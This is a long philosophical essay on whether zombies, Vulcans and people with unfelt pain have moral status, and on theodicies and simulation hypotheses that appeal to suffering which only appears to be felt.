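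To test the strong conclusion, Chalmers asks whether to save one conscious chicken or a planet of humanlike zombies. If the planet has eight billion zombies and a chicken counts for a thousandth of a human, anyone who saves the chicken must think that a zombie counts for less than one eight-trillionth of a human, which is practically nothing. People disagree much more about this case, and Chalmers wavers.

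Chalmers is still unsure in a later article, *Sentience and Moral Status*. He would definitely save one human over one zombie, and with somewhat less confidence one human over five zombies, but he has no clear intuition about whether to kill one chicken to save a planet of zombies. In practice he would kill the chicken, even if he were certain that the zombies felt nothing, because he might be wrong that only consciousness matters. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that zombies matter as much as chickens, a planet of eight billion zombies is worth eight million chickens in expectation.

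The same reasoning applies to the first case. Someone who gives a 10% chance that zombies count as much as humans, and a 90% chance that they count for nothing, should treat five zombies as worth half a human and kill them. If the first chance is above 20%, they should save the zombies.

Chalmers also allows that intelligence, rationality and agency might give zombies some moral status without consciousness. Some environmentalists think that trees matter for their own sake, and if a tree can matter in this way, a zombie presumably can too. He therefore concludes that a lifelong zombie probably has no moral status, but may have a little.

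None of this makes it acceptable to kill simulated people. Chalmers expects them to be conscious, so he would not kill five of them to save one ordinary human. If computers can't support experience, the five are zombies and his answer should change.

### Whether a being has to be able to suffer

Sentientism is the view that a being must be sentient to have moral status, but philosophers use "sentient" in two ways. Peter Singer uses it for the capacity to suffer or to experience enjoyment or happiness. If a being lacks that capacity, he writes, "there is nothing to be taken into account". He reasons that a being matters for its own sake only if it has interests, and that a being that can't feel good or bad can't have any. Chalmers prefers a broader version, in which any kind of conscious experience may be enough.

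Zombies have no moral status on either version, but the two versions differ on Vulcans. A Vulcan may want to advance science or raise a family, even though nothing ever feels good or bad to it. In *Reality+*, Chalmers says it would obviously be wrong to kill a planet of Vulcans to save one ordinary human, and monstrous to kill a single Vulcan to get to work an hour sooner. He thinks it would still be monstrous if the Vulcan didn't care whether it lived or died. In an earlier 80,000 Hours interview, *David Chalmers on the nature and ethics of consciousness*, he also firmly rejects killing five Vulcans to save one human.

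The planet case proves little by itself, since anyone who thinks a Vulcan counts for more than one eight-billionth of a human would spare the planet. Sparing the five requires a Vulcan to count for more than a fifth of a human. Chalmers thinks a Vulcan counts for about as much as a human, though in a choice between one of each, the joy or suffering in the human's future might decide it.

Chalmers supports this with an argument about people who have only extremely faint feelings. If these people count fully and Vulcans don't count at all, a tiny difference in feeling makes a huge moral difference. If these people count only a fraction as much as others, then real people with a narrow emotional range presumably count for less too, which he finds monstrous.

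A supporter of Singer could reply that Chalmers has a similar problem. A being that has one dim conscious thought a year is very nearly a zombie, yet on Chalmers's view that thought gives it moral status. Any view that bases moral status on whether a being has some capacity will draw a sharp line between beings that barely differ. The argument gives a good reason not to rank people by how strongly they feel, but a much weaker reason to think a being with no feelings has moral status.

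Chalmers's Vulcans show no joy or anger, so if one slips on an icy step, breaks her leg and screams, the scream needs explaining. She might be acting, because she has learnt that people hurry when they hear screams. Or she might be what Smithies, in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status* (2025), calls a hedonic zombie, someone whose thoughts and perceptions are conscious but in whom unconscious processes do everything that pleasure and pain do in other people. In both cases she hears herself scream and knows that her leg is broken, but nothing about it feels bad. On Singer's view, the ambulance crew has no reason to help her for her own sake. On Chalmers's view it does, because a broken leg makes it harder for her to do things she wants to do, but a painkiller would be pointless.

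### Whether anything can matter to a Vulcan

Smithies defends a view close to Singer's and argues that neither zombies nor Vulcans have moral status. He agrees it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to shorten a drive. But he argues that it would also be monstrous to destroy a rainforest or a great painting for that reason, and neither has moral status. They matter because conscious beings value them, and Vulcans might matter in the same way. In reply, Chalmers stipulates that the Vulcan's death affects nobody else with moral status, and he still thinks killing it would be about as bad as killing a human.

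Smithies also warns that it is easy to imagine a Vulcan wrongly. He adapts an example from Fred Feldman, in which a motorcyclist has had such a strong anaesthetic that he feels no sensations but is pleased to have survived his accident. A Vulcan can't be pleased even in this way. Someone who pictures a dedicated Vulcan scientist may wrongly imagine that she takes quiet satisfaction in her work.

Smithies's main argument starts from the resonance constraint, the principle that nothing can be good for someone who would be completely indifferent to it. In his version, a being's life can go well or badly only if the being has desires or similar attitudes that give it reasons to act. He then argues that only the capacity to feel pleased or displeased can supply such reasons.

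The philosopher Warren Quinn's example of Radioman is meant to show why. Radioman has an urge to turn on every radio he sees, but he doesn't want music or news, gets no pleasure from it, and isn't trying to achieve anything else. Quinn thought this urge gave Radioman no reason to turn on a radio, and Smithies thinks a Vulcan's urge to advance science is no better, however complicated it is. Chalmers answers that a Vulcan, unlike Radioman, believes science is important. Smithies had anticipated this and argues that a belief about what is valuable can only pass on whatever justification it already has. Chalmers points out that the same argument would cast doubt on beliefs about mathematics, whose justification also has to start somewhere. This seems a good reply. People often do what they think is right without enjoying the prospect, and they seem to have a reason to do it.

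Smithies has a stronger case against the claim that every conscious being counts. He imagines the Blob, a creature that drifts along the ocean floor, sees red things and thinks "That is red". It can't move itself and doesn't care about anything, including whether it goes on existing. Nobody could benefit it by bringing it more red things or harm it by taking them away. Chalmers isn't sure about a simpler blob that has only occasional experiences of brightness, but he believes a blob that can think probably has moral status, perhaps even full status. He tentatively suggests that any kind of consciousness gives a being partial moral status and conscious thought gives it full status. He acknowledges that this view may need further conditions if many animals turn out to have conscious thoughts.

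Luke Roelofs has proposed a compromise called motivational sentientism, which gives moral status to beings whose conscious states can motivate them. It includes Vulcans with goals but excludes zombies and the Blob. Chalmers finds it much more plausible than Singer's view but still too narrow, because it would leave out a being that thought about mathematics all day without being moved to do anything.

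Smithies's most serious challenge is to explain why consciousness matters if feelings don't. If a Vulcan counts because she has goals, then so does a zombie with the same goals, and if she counts because she is conscious, then so does the Blob. In a discussion of *would you kill a vulcan to save a shrimp*, one commenter says they would feel as bad about lying to a zombie or trampling on its plans as they would if it were a Vulcan. Chalmers answers that goals, knowledge and friendship have value for a being only if it is conscious, because nothing means anything to a being that isn't. He calls this explanation speculative, and it comes close to restating the view it is supposed to explain.

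In *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View*, van der Deijl (2025) argues that sentience confers moral status because it gives a being a level of welfare. He rejects two common explanations, that consciousness is valuable to whoever has it and that it gives a being the capacity for welfare. His view might help explain why Vulcans have moral status, because a life in which nothing feels good or bad could have a welfare level of zero, while a stone has no welfare level at all. But it would still be hard to say why a zombie with the same goals, successes and failures as a Vulcan has no welfare level.

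The dispute could affect how people should treat AI systems. Chalmers thinks these systems may be able to perceive and think consciously before they can feel pleasure or pain. On Singer's view, nobody could wrong such a system, but on Chalmers's view, treating it as a mere tool might do enormous harm.

### Harm that nobody feels

Other philosophers think that a being's desires can matter morally even if it has no phenomenal consciousness. The question matters to Carruthers, in *Sympathy and subjectivity* (1999), because he thinks that most animals have no phenomenal consciousness. If sympathy is appropriate only for felt states, it would then be a mistake to feel sorry for an injured dog.

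Some patients on morphine feel pain but don't mind it. Carruthers concludes that what harms a person in pain is wanting the sensation to stop when it doesn't, not the sensation itself. He adds that the person has to know that the desire has not been met. In one of his examples, a widow leaves Earth forever on a rocket with no radio, and lightning later destroys the statue she had put up to her husband. Carruthers thinks this doesn't harm her, even though she badly wanted the statue to stand, because she will never find out.

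Carruthers next imagines Phenumb, a man who experiences sights, sounds and pains normally but feels no satisfaction when he succeeds and no disappointment when he fails. Phenumb still has projects, says which ones matter to him and asks for help with them. Carruthers thinks it is obviously appropriate to sympathise when one of these projects fails. Since Phenumb feels no disappointment, the harm must lie in wanting something while believing that it hasn't happened.

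The last step extends the argument from Phenumb to a being with no phenomenal consciousness. Phenumb knows he has the desire, but Carruthers argues that this knowledge makes no difference, because the desire is frustrated, not his knowledge of it. If so, a frustrated desire can be just as bad for a dog or a zombie as it is for Phenumb.

This step is much less convincing than the earlier ones. Phenumb's life is full of experience, and anyone who imagines his failure imagines a conscious man learning about it. Chalmers thinks that desires without feelings are enough to give a conscious being moral status, but he doesn't have the same intuition about a zombie. Carruthers replies that people can't imagine an unconscious state from the inside, so they may fail to sympathise with one only because their imagination is limited. That may explain why people don't sympathise with zombies, but it isn't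 evidence that anything bad happens to a zombie.

Carruthers's conclusion is also modest. He argues that sympathy for unconscious frustration can be appropriate, but leaves open whether morality ever requires it. In a later article he calls the harm "an extremely thin one", since it consists only of a frustrated desire without any disappointment. In *Suffering without Subjectivity* (2004), he goes further and argues that states like pain and grief can amount to suffering even when there is nothing it is like to be in them. Many philosophers would deny that such a state is suffering.

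If every frustrated desire counts morally, there may be far too many victims. Companies pursue goals and often fail, and there are serious arguments that they have beliefs and desires of their own. Yet nobody feels sympathy for Samsung, as Mogensen (2024) remarks in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*. He thinks that getting what you want makes your life better only if you want it with something like enthusiasm. Someone who politely leaves the last slice of pizza does what she decided to do, but she still gives up something she would have liked. Companies have no enthusiasm, so on his view they are not victims when their desires are frustrated.

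Mogensen thinks that emotions may not have to be conscious, which leaves open whether some zombies have moral standing. In experiments by Kent Berridge and Piotr Winkielman, people saw happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly to notice them. The expression affected how much of a lemon-lime drink thirsty participants poured and drank, but not how they said they felt. The participants may have had an unconscious emotion, or a conscious one too slight or short to report. Either way, a small change in how appealing a drink seems is very different from terror, so the experiments don't show that terror could be unconscious.

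Mogensen illustrates a stronger emotion with a thought experiment by Shelly Kagan. A scientist visits a planet of robots that make art, form friendships and raise families but have no conscious experience. The scientist captures a small robot to cut it open, and its mother runs up and begs for its life. Kagan thinks it would obviously be wrong to go on, and that being an agent with preferences about one's own life is enough for moral status. Mogensen agrees that it would be wrong, but thinks this is because the robots have emotions. He admits the case is only weak evidence, because it is hard to imagine a desperate mother who feels nothing.

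The mother's pleading is apparent suffering, which affects people whether or not the suffering is felt. A recording of the same words would also be hard to listen to. A better test would remove the pleading by imagining robots with the same goals and emotions, expressed only as changes in a column of numbers. Anyone who would still refuse to cut up the small robot has a real reason to think that zombies count, but someone who would hesitate much less was probably responding to the behaviour.

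Others challenge sentientism without relying on such cases. Levy (2024), in *Consciousness ain't all that*, argues that many accounts of why consciousness matters are circular and can't explain why some beings seem to have more moral status than others. He thinks we should take seriously the idea that moral status is based on functional properties, meaning what a mind can do. Phenomenal consciousness may be enough for a being to count but may contribute little to how much it counts. *The In(significance) of Sentience* (2026) proposes intelligence, defined as solving problems and pursuing goals, as a broader basis that also covers plants and AI. Zombies would count under that definition, but chess programs probably would too, and few people think that beating a chess program wrongs it.

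Kammerer argues in *Ethics without sentience* (2022) that if the mind is entirely physical, phenomenal consciousness is probably not especially important morally. People believe it is important mainly because it seems so from the inside, and they have less reason to trust that impression if the mind is physical. It may also be vague which physical processes count as conscious, and it would be strange for so much to depend on a vague boundary. But the boundary between having a desire and not having one is also vague, so replacing consciousness with desire wouldn't avoid this problem. Leonard Dung has defended sentientism against Kammerer's arguments, and Kammerer has replied in *Sentientism still under threat* (2024).

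In *Defending Sentientism*, Veit and Browning, who study animal sentience, defend the more common view against similar arguments by Joshua Shepherd. Neither side has won the debate. The case for counting zombies is strongest as a reason for doubt, since nobody has given a fully satisfying explanation of why goals should matter only when their owner is conscious.

### If there is nothing for a zombie to lack

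Illusionists think the trolley problem contains a mistake, because they deny that experience has the special phenomenal properties that zombies supposedly lack. In their view, people have experiences, including pains, but are under an illusion about what these experiences are. Dennett argued that consciousness can't be removed while every mental process stays intact, just as someone's health can't be removed while every part of their body works perfectly.

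For an illusionist, therefore, a being whose mind works exactly like a human's isn't a zombie in any sense that matters. Five such beings count for five times as much as one human, so the driver should let the trolley hit the human. The same isn't true of a recording or a lookup table, because they lack most of the processes that make up human pain.

Some critics think illusionism has terrible consequences for ethics, since if pain has no felt quality, it may seem that there is nothing wrong with causing it. Frankish (2024), in *The ethical implications of illusionism*, replies that illusionism doesn't deny that consciousness exists or imply that it has no ethical value. If he is right, torture is as bad as everyone thought, and illusionism changes only the theory of what the victim's pain consists of. Kammerer's argument makes this harder to accept, because many people seem to care about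 pain for the felt quality that illusionists deny. But people cared about pain long before they had any theory of it, and someone who becomes an illusionist will still want treatment for a toothache.

Illusionists also judge the screaming Vulcan differently. On their view, she isn't suffering if she is acting. But if unconscious processes in her do everything that pain does in other people, including seizing her attention and making her desperate for them to stop, then she is in pain, and it was a mistake to describe her as a Vulcan.

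### A person who is a zombie for an hour

The woman in the simulated city is an ordinary conscious person who, under Turchin's proposal, becomes a zombie only while she would otherwise be in agony. During that time she has no experience, like someone in dreamless sleep or under a general anaesthetic. Hardly anyone thinks people lose their moral status every night, and Singer's and Chalmers's views don't imply that they do, since both tie status to a capacity rather than to what someone is feeling at the moment. In *Reality+*, Chalmers denies moral status only to beings that lack the capacity for consciousness and will never have it.

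She can have full moral status but different needs from the people around her. Suppose the ambulance crew finds her screaming next to a quiet man who is conscious and in pain. If the crew has one dose of painkiller and knows that she feels nothing, it should give the dose to him. If both are bleeding to death and the crew has enough blood for one, her lack of experience gives the crew no reason to prefer him, because she has as much of her life to lose as he does.

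Most of the philosophers don't discuss this case, but their views imply fairly clear verdicts on it and on the other two beings.

| View | Lifelong zombie | Person zombified for an hour | Vulcan who acts hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only beings that can feel good or bad count | No status | Full status, but no suffering during the hour | No status |
| Any conscious being counts | Probably no status | Full status, but no suffering during the hour | Status, perhaps full, but no suffering |
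| Frustrated desires can count without consciousness | May count | Full status, and the hour may still harm her | Harmed if she wants something and knows she hasn't got it |
| Unconscious emotions can count | Counts if it has them | Full status, and the hour may harm her if they continue | Harmed if an unconscious emotion makes her scream |
| Illusionism | Counts like a human if its mind works like one | In pain, unless her mental processes change | In pain only if she has all the processes that make up pain |

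In the last three rows, the switch may not spare her much. If the makers remove only the experience and leave all her mental processes running, she still wants the pain to stop and registers that it hasn't, which Carruthers considers the basic harm. In an earlier book, he described Penelope, whose unconscious leg pains make her rub her legs and sometimes scream. He thought then that nobody should feel sorry for her, since the pains don't bother her. He later gave up this argument because the conscious Penelope knows about her unconscious pains only from the outside, as other people do, so her lack of concern doesn't show that they don't matter. The argument wouldn't apply to the zombified woman anyway, because she has no conscious side to be unconcerned.

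Makers who took such views seriously would have to replace her with something simpler, such as a script with no desires or emotions. They would then be pausing her and saving her mind while the script produced the screams, not turning her into a zombie for an hour. They could delete the script without affecting her, but deleting her saved mind would kill her.

The comparison with sleep is also imperfect. A sleeper's brain can produce experience as soon as something wakes her. If the makers have moved the woman to a machine that can't support experience, she will regain consciousness only if they move her back. This dependence doesn't seem to lower her moral status. A patient under anaesthetic may also depend on someone else to turn it off, and that gives the anaesthetist more responsibility for her.

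It is harder to say how much future consciousness matters for a being that has never been conscious. Suppose the makers build a zombie today and plan to switch on its experience for the first time tomorrow. Chalmers's wording doesn't exclude this zombie, since it will be conscious one day. But the same is true of a human embryo, and people disagree sharply about whether that is enough for moral standing. The zombified woman's claim doesn't depend on the answer, because she already has a life she cares about, and destroying her during the hour would take away the rest of it.

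The switch might also fail to turn back on, and the woman would then go home, heal and return to work without ever feeling anything again. Charles Siewert has asked whether people would accept an operation that removed all their experience and left their behaviour unchanged, and many would refuse. Smithies would miss drinking wine and thinking about philosophy, though he has no preference between a permanent coma and a future in which he experiences only a tune stuck in his head. On Singer's view, the failure would be as bad for the woman as dying, and on Chalmers's it would be as bad or nearly as bad. On Carruthers's view she could still have projects that go well or badly, and an illusionist would say she had lost nothing if all her mental processes were the same as before.

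The makers could save a copy of her mind before the accident and restore it if the switch failed. They would need to check the switch itself, because they could not tell from anything she said or did that it had failed.

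## A creator who lets suffering appear without being felt

The makers of a simulated city might not notice that a woman's experience had not resumed. But most Jews, Christians and Muslims conceive of God as all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good. Such a creator would know who felt what, could remove any pain, and would presumably want to. Yet people and animals seem to suffer.

A theodicy is an attempt to explain why God would allow suffering. Many appeal to free will, since God might have good reason to let people make their own choices, including cruel ones. This doesn't obviously explain natural evil, such as disease and earthquakes. William Rowe's best-known example is a fawn that is badly burned in a forest fire started by lightning and dies after five days of agony. No one's choice caused its suffering, and no good seems to come of it.

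Bostrom's suggestion that all memories of suffering are false would mean that neither the fawn nor anyone else has suffered, but anyone with a toothache can refute it from their own experience. The view that only animals feel nothing is harder to refute, because people can check only their own experience, and the view allows that humans feel pain.

### Animals that feel no pain

Descartes's followers at Port-Royal held that animals were machines. In *Nature Red in Tooth and Claw* (2008), the philosopher Michael Murray defends a modern version of this idea as one of several possible explanations of animal suffering. As Mylan Engel says in a review of the book, any one of them, if true, would make what we see in nature compatible with God's existence.

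In *God, Animals and Zombies*, Lynch (2011) says that Murray's neo-Cartesian explanation relies on the higher-order thought theory of consciousness. On this theory, a mental state is felt only if its owner also has a thought about being in that state. The burned fawn is in a state that makes it cry out and struggle, but it can't think about being in that state, so it feels nothing. It has access consciousness without phenomenal consciousness. William Lane Craig considers a weaker version of the explanation one of Murray's strongest points. In *Animal Pain Re-visited* (Craig and Murray, 2014), he describes it as the claim that animals lack a first-person perspective on their pain. A fawn might then be in pain without being aware that it was. On Metzinger's account, it would not be suffering if it had no sense of itself as the one in pain.

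Murray doesn't claim to know that any of this is true. He thinks an explanation succeeds if people would not be justified in rejecting it, given everything else they justifiably accept. Lynch takes this to mean that the explanation must be as plausible as not.

A substantial chance that animals feel nothing would considerably weaken the argument from animal suffering. Suppose real animal suffering on this scale is a tenth as likely if God exists as if God doesn't, while merely apparent suffering is equally likely either way. If there is a 50% chance that animals feel nothing, what we see in nature is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.55 times as likely if God exists as if God doesn't. The evidence would then roughly halve the odds that God exists instead of cutting them to a tenth. But if the chance that animals feel nothing is only 1%, the figure is 0.109, and the argument is almost as strong as before.

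Lynch thinks the chance is far too low. Many animals behave as people do when hurt and have similar anatomy, and painkillers and anaesthetics work on them. He accepts that this isn't proof. His strongest objection is that babies can't think about their own mental states either. If the theory is right, the babies surgeons once operated on with little or no pain relief felt nothing. Lynch concludes that if babies feel pain, the theory is false. He adds that the same reasoning could imply that other adults are zombies, since access consciousness alone might account for everything they do.

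Engel notes, in a passage that the blog exapologist reproduced in *quote of day* (2012), that animals tend to injure themselves after surgeons cut their sensory nerves, which suggests that feeling pain helps them survive. But cutting the nerves also stops the brain from detecting the damage, so Murray could reply that the animals need the signal and not the feeling.

The neo-Cartesian view is possible, but the objection about babies probably keeps its chance of being true well below 50%. Halper, Williford and colleagues (2023) argue in *Neo-Cartesianism and the expanded problem of animal suffering* that animal suffering challenges belief in God even more than philosophers have recognised.

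### Suffering that nobody sees

Nobody sees Rowe's fawn die, so someone defending God's goodness could deny that animals ever suffer when nobody is watching and still believe that a dog yelping in front of its owner is in pain.

We know fires kill animals when no one is around, because people find the carcasses. But a carcass doesn't show that the fawn suffered for five days. It might have passed out in the first few seconds, or struggled on without experiencing anything, like the woman in Turchin's kitchen fire. A hidden camera could rule out the first possibility but not the second.

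The case for unseen suffering is that animals seem to suffer when people see them burn, and a fawn's nerves presumably work the same way when it burns alone. People make the same sort of inference when they assume a fridge stays cold with its door shut. To reject it, someone would need a reason to think that being seen makes a difference. The obvious reason is that God would not allow pointless agony, but this will persuade only people who are already confident that God exists.

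If unseen suffering did not occur, nearly all animal suffering would disappear. Animals lived for several hundred million years before there were any people. If we assume 300 million years for animals and 300,000 for humans, humans could have witnessed animal suffering for only about 0.1% of that time.

The remaining 0.1% would be harder to explain. A God who spares the animals that nobody sees could also spare the others. Even if people need to see suffering to become compassionate, they would learn just as much from a fawn that only appeared to suffer. If an animal felt pain only when someone was watching, a ranger who went looking for an injured fawn would cause its pain by finding it.

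The point about compassion also applies to human pain. A woman who slips on an icy step and screams gives a passer-by the chance to be kind whether or not she feels anything. If creating that chance were God's only reason for allowing her accident, her agony would be unnecessary. Courage is different, because she can't bravely endure pain she doesn't feel.

### Blaming the simulators

The simulation solution accepts that both the fawn and the woman suffer. Dainton (2002), in *Innocence Lost*, suggested that the people who set up the simulation we live in may be to blame for such suffering. God would have made the world outside it, which might contain far less natural evil, and let its inhabitants act freely. An earthquake in our world would then be a moral evil, because somebody chose to build a world with earthquakes. In his later article, Dainton compares asking why there is so much disease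 to asking why there is so much violence in the *Grand Theft Auto* games, since designers would have put both there.

His solution doesn't depend on computers being able to feel. The makers could have connected biological brains to a simulated environment or built an artificial planet, perhaps a miniature one. He argues that people who are certain God exists and can't find a better explanation of natural evil should conclude that they almost certainly live in an artificial world. But that conclusion is only as secure as their certainty about God. Someone with the same certainty who preferred Murray's explanation could conclude instead that animals feel nothing.

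Older theodicies blame natural evil on demons or the sin of the first humans. Crummett (2020), in *The real advantages of the simulation solution to the problem of natural evil*, argues that simulators are a better explanation. Animals were suffering long before any human could sin, and an inconclusive war between angels and demons would be unlikely to leave a universe so finely tuned for life. Simulators could have designed the whole universe while being indifferent rather than kind or cruel.

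Crummett also suggests that our creators may not have realised we would be conscious, and so wrongly thought they were making a world of unfelt suffering. He still blames them, because they must have known there was some chance that we would be conscious. If they gave a 5% chance that eight billion simulated people would feel everything that happened to them, they should have counted this as exposing 400 million people, in expectation, to harms such as cancer and earthquakes.

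*The Omission Theodicy* argues that the best evidence against God is that nature distributes suffering without regard to what people deserve or can learn from. It explains this by supposing that angels or aliens could have protected life on Earth but neglected to. Simulators who wrongly believed that nobody would feel anything would explain it equally well, because they would have had no reason to care who got hurt.

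The simulation solution still has to explain why God would let simulators create a world with suffering. *The Omission Theodicy* acknowledges that any appeal to free will faces the objection that the freedom is not worth the suffering. It also criticizes the simulation solution for diluting the belief that God created our universe, since God would have created it only indirectly, perhaps through several layers of simulation.

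### Whether such a creator would be a deceiver

If the fawn feels nothing, God has made a world that looks far worse than it is. Murray gives an evolutionary explanation of why people tend to think animals are conscious, whether or not they are. Lynch replies that this doesn't explain why a good God would create a world that appears to contain so much pointless suffering.

A Victorian debate about fossils raised the same issue. In *Omphalos* (1857), Philip Gosse proposed that God made the Earth recently but with signs of great age. Gosse didn't think God was trying to fool anyone. A typical full-grown oak has growth rings, even if God has just made it, and a typical adult man has a navel, even if he was never born. Gosse thought that anyone misled by these signs had only themselves to blame, for forgetting what God can do.

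Crummett quotes Murray's objection that this defence doesn't cover the fossils in the sandstone at Medicine Rocks in Montana. Sandstone can be typical without containing fossils, so a God who added them would seem to be "a trickster or a deceiver". Crummett thinks the problem is worse, because the fossils agree with the evidence from genetics, geology and cosmology. God would have had no reason to coordinate all this evidence unless he meant to give a false impression.

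Murray's objection to Gosse also seems to count against his own theodicy. A fawn may need to pull away from a fire, as an oak needs rings, but it doesn't need to look as if it is in agony. *The Omission Theodicy* imagines aliens who avoid injury without pain, perhaps because they feel delight at escaping or because their reactions to damage seem to them like reflexes. God could have made animals like that. Murray might answer that unfelt cries are useful because they bring help or warn the herd. That is a reasonable explanation of the cries, but brain anatomy and the effects of morphine also suggest that animals feel pain. If a good God is only half as likely to allow misleading appearances on this scale as a godless universe is to produce them, the earlier figure of 0.55 falls to 0.3.

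Implanted memories are a more direct kind of deception. The woman on the icy step might defend her makers as Gosse defended God, by saying that people with healed fractures typically remember the pain. But her makers would also have arranged the scream that the neighbours heard, the ambulance crew's notes and the phone call to her sister. Like the fossils, these fit together into a consistent history, but the suffering in it never happened.

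In 2002, Dainton considered what he called the Deception Objection. He thought it had considerable force against anyone who ran a simulation of all human history, because they would be deceiving billions of people for thousands of years. He saw nothing wrong with a tired worker in the 22nd century choosing to spend two days believing that he lived during the Napoleonic Wars. The worker's delusion is short, harmless and self-imposed, whereas people born in a simulation never agreed to be deceived.

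In his later article, Dainton is less worried about large simulations. He distinguishes a solitary simulation, in which one person meets only the appearances of others, from a communal one with many real inhabitants. If everyone who enters a simulated room finds a table there, believing there is a table is not much of a mistake. This defence works well for tables but not for agony. Other people can check the woman's cast and limp, but if she felt nothing on the step, her belief that she was in agony is false, however many people share it.

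Being deceived in this way is still much better than being in agony. If her memory and her later dread of ice are the same either way, almost anyone choosing in advance would accept a false memory to avoid ten minutes of agony. The choice is closer with a stubbed toe, and a person who cares a great deal about knowing her own past might prefer to feel the pain.

The deception can do serious harm, though. Suppose a woman remembers an agonising labour that her makers skipped, and decides not to have a second child because she couldn't face it again. They would have skipped the second labour too, so she has given up a child she wanted to avoid a pain she would never have felt.

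Choosing a lesser wrong is excusable only when there is no better option. Murray says that God may permit an evil only if the good it secures was impossible without that evil or something at least as bad. An all-powerful God could have given the woman a painless labour and an accurate memory of it. The false memory would therefore need its own justification, even though it is much less bad than the pain.

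### What happens if people believe it

Lynch quotes an eyewitness who reported that the Port-Royal Cartesians beat dogs with indifference and laughed at anyone who pitied the animals. They compared the dogs' cries to the noise of a spring, and they nailed dogs to boards by their paws and cut them open alive to watch the blood circulate.

Murray wants to avoid this result. He uses Kant's argument that cruelty to animals leads to cruelty to people, and also suggests that animals have value as part of God's creation. Lynch replies that these are the wrong reasons to object to cruelty to animals. He imagines someone in the American South arguing that slaves don't feel their beatings, but that beating them is wrong because it might lead to the abuse of white people and because slaves are part of God's creation. The conclusion is right, but the argument leaves out what the beatings do to the slaves.

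Murray's own standard gives a better reason for restraint. If it is only as plausible as not that dogs feel nothing, there is still a 50% chance that a dog nailed to a board is in agony. That much doubt would greatly weaken the argument against God, but it would only halve the dog's expected suffering, and nobody should treat an animal that way when there is an even chance that it suffers.

Simulation arguments can encourage the same carelessness about people. The economist Robin Hanson once advised anyone who might be living in a simulation to "care less about others", among other things. Dainton suspected that anyone who tried to follow all of Hanson's advice would become so obnoxious that the simulators would switch them off sooner. He also noticed that such doubts can comfort people who regret what they have done, because they can hope that the consequences weren't real. A driver who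 has injured a child might take comfort in this, but it would be bad for him to believe it while driving.

The danger is greatest when a creator removes only some of the suffering. Suppose the creator skips 90% of agonies and announces this. If people then become half as likely to help anyone who screams, the 10% who are really in agony get half as much help. The creator might do better to say nothing. The blogger Philosophy Bear thinks that simulators would owe us the truth about our situation, but that even a fairly modest justification could excuse withholding it. Protecting the people who are still in pain seems a good enough justification.

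### Makers who are neither all-powerful nor perfectly good

Only some of these arguments apply to simulators as well as to God. The danger that people will stop helping one another is the same whoever made the world, because it depends on what its inhabitants believe.

The case against animal zombies is weaker in a simulation. Real deer have nerves and brains like ours, so they probably feel pain as we do. Simulated deer might have only the anatomy that someone has looked at, with a simple script moving their legs. The objection about babies is also weaker, because the makers could simulate every baby in full and use a script for every fawn without believing any particular theory of consciousness. If nobody ever sees a fawn alive, the makers can skip the script and create only a carcass for a ranger to find.

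The deception objection is also weaker against simulators than against God, who could always have prevented the agony without deceiving anyone. Simulators who want to reproduce a real history, as Turchin's AI does, may have to choose between causing the agony and planting a false memory of it. In that case, sparing people the agony excuses the deception, but only if the simulators had a good enough reason to re-run that history.

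A simulator can also be good without being perfect. Philosophy Bear proposes that a good person is one who doesn't cause others substantial harm without a strong enough justification, and imagines how a simulator might defend herself by that standard. She is running the world for research or entertainment, with limited computing power, and would lose her funding if she made it a paradise. She has made sure that every life is worth living, perhaps by running the most miserable ones in less detail. Her creatures would rather exist than not, so she argues that she hasn't wronged them.

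Her defence is coherent, but the value of the rest of a life doesn't justify including an agony that she could leave out without spoiling her research. Similarly, parents may not hurt their child for an experiment, even if they are glad to have had the child and the child is glad to be alive. Her limited resources are a fair excuse for not building a paradise, but they don't excuse simulating five days of agony in a fawn that nobody will ever see, since leaving the agony out would use fewer resources.

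## How much a simulated world with unfelt suffering would weigh

A simulator short of computing power could leave out far more than the suffering of one unseen fawn. She could simulate a single mind in full and fill the rest of the city with shadow-people, who are simulated only in enough detail to convince that one person. Bostrom calls this a me-simulation. Almost all the apparent suffering in it would be unfelt, but so would almost all the apparent happiness.

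### One mind among shadow-people

It isn't obvious to Bostrom that shadow-people are possible, since they would have to behave just like humans without having conscious experience. He also doesn't know how much less computing power they would need than conscious people. A stranger who walks past in the street could be simulated in little detail, but a husband of 40 years would need a sense of humour, a shared past and an answer to anything his wife might ask. Anything that could supply all that may well be conscious.

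Tomasik (2016), in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism*, concludes that anyone in a simulation probably has real friends and family. Those friends and family would behave more believably if the people they dealt with were also real, and the same applies to those people in turn, so it might be easiest to simulate everybody at once. He still allows for "solipsish" simulations, which contain a few real people in a small area for a short time. These fall between Dainton's individual and communal simulations.

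Me-simulations would have to be extremely common before anyone should expect to be in one. An ancestor-simulation contains about 100 billion people and a me-simulation contains only one, so most simulated people would be in me-simulations only if these outnumbered ancestor-simulations by more than about 100 billion to one. If the ratio were a billion to one, about 1% of simulated people would be in me-simulations.

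Worlds made up mostly of shadow-people are also an inefficient way to produce conscious minds. Suppose a shadow-person takes 1% as much computation to run as a conscious one. A city with one conscious person and 999 shadow-people then takes about 11 times as much computation as that person alone. A simulator interested in one particular woman might accept this, but one who wants many conscious people would do better to make everyone in the city conscious.

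### A ledger for a city of 1,000 people

The simplest way to weigh such worlds is to add up the good their inhabitants feel and subtract the suffering they feel. Suppose a city has 1,000 people, and each of them feels 100 units of good and 60 units of suffering over a lifetime, including the distress of remembering it. The total is 1,000 × (100 − 60) = 40,000. If the makers skip all the suffering and implant memories that cause each person 5 units of distress, the total rises to 1,000 × (100 − 5) = 95,000. If everyone is a zombie, the total is 0, even if they laugh and scream. If one person is conscious and the rest are shadow-people, the total is 40.

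The zombie city could still benefit people outside it, though the ledger leaves out such benefits. For example, Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, suggests using unconscious simulated subjects in vaccine trials that deliberately infect their subjects.

The makers can't be certain that skipping works. If there is a 10% chance that it fails and everyone feels all the suffering, the expected total is 0.9 × 95,000 + 0.1 × 40,000 = 89,500. If skipping fails in this way, the city is no worse off than if the makers had never tried, so trying makes sense even if it will probably fail.

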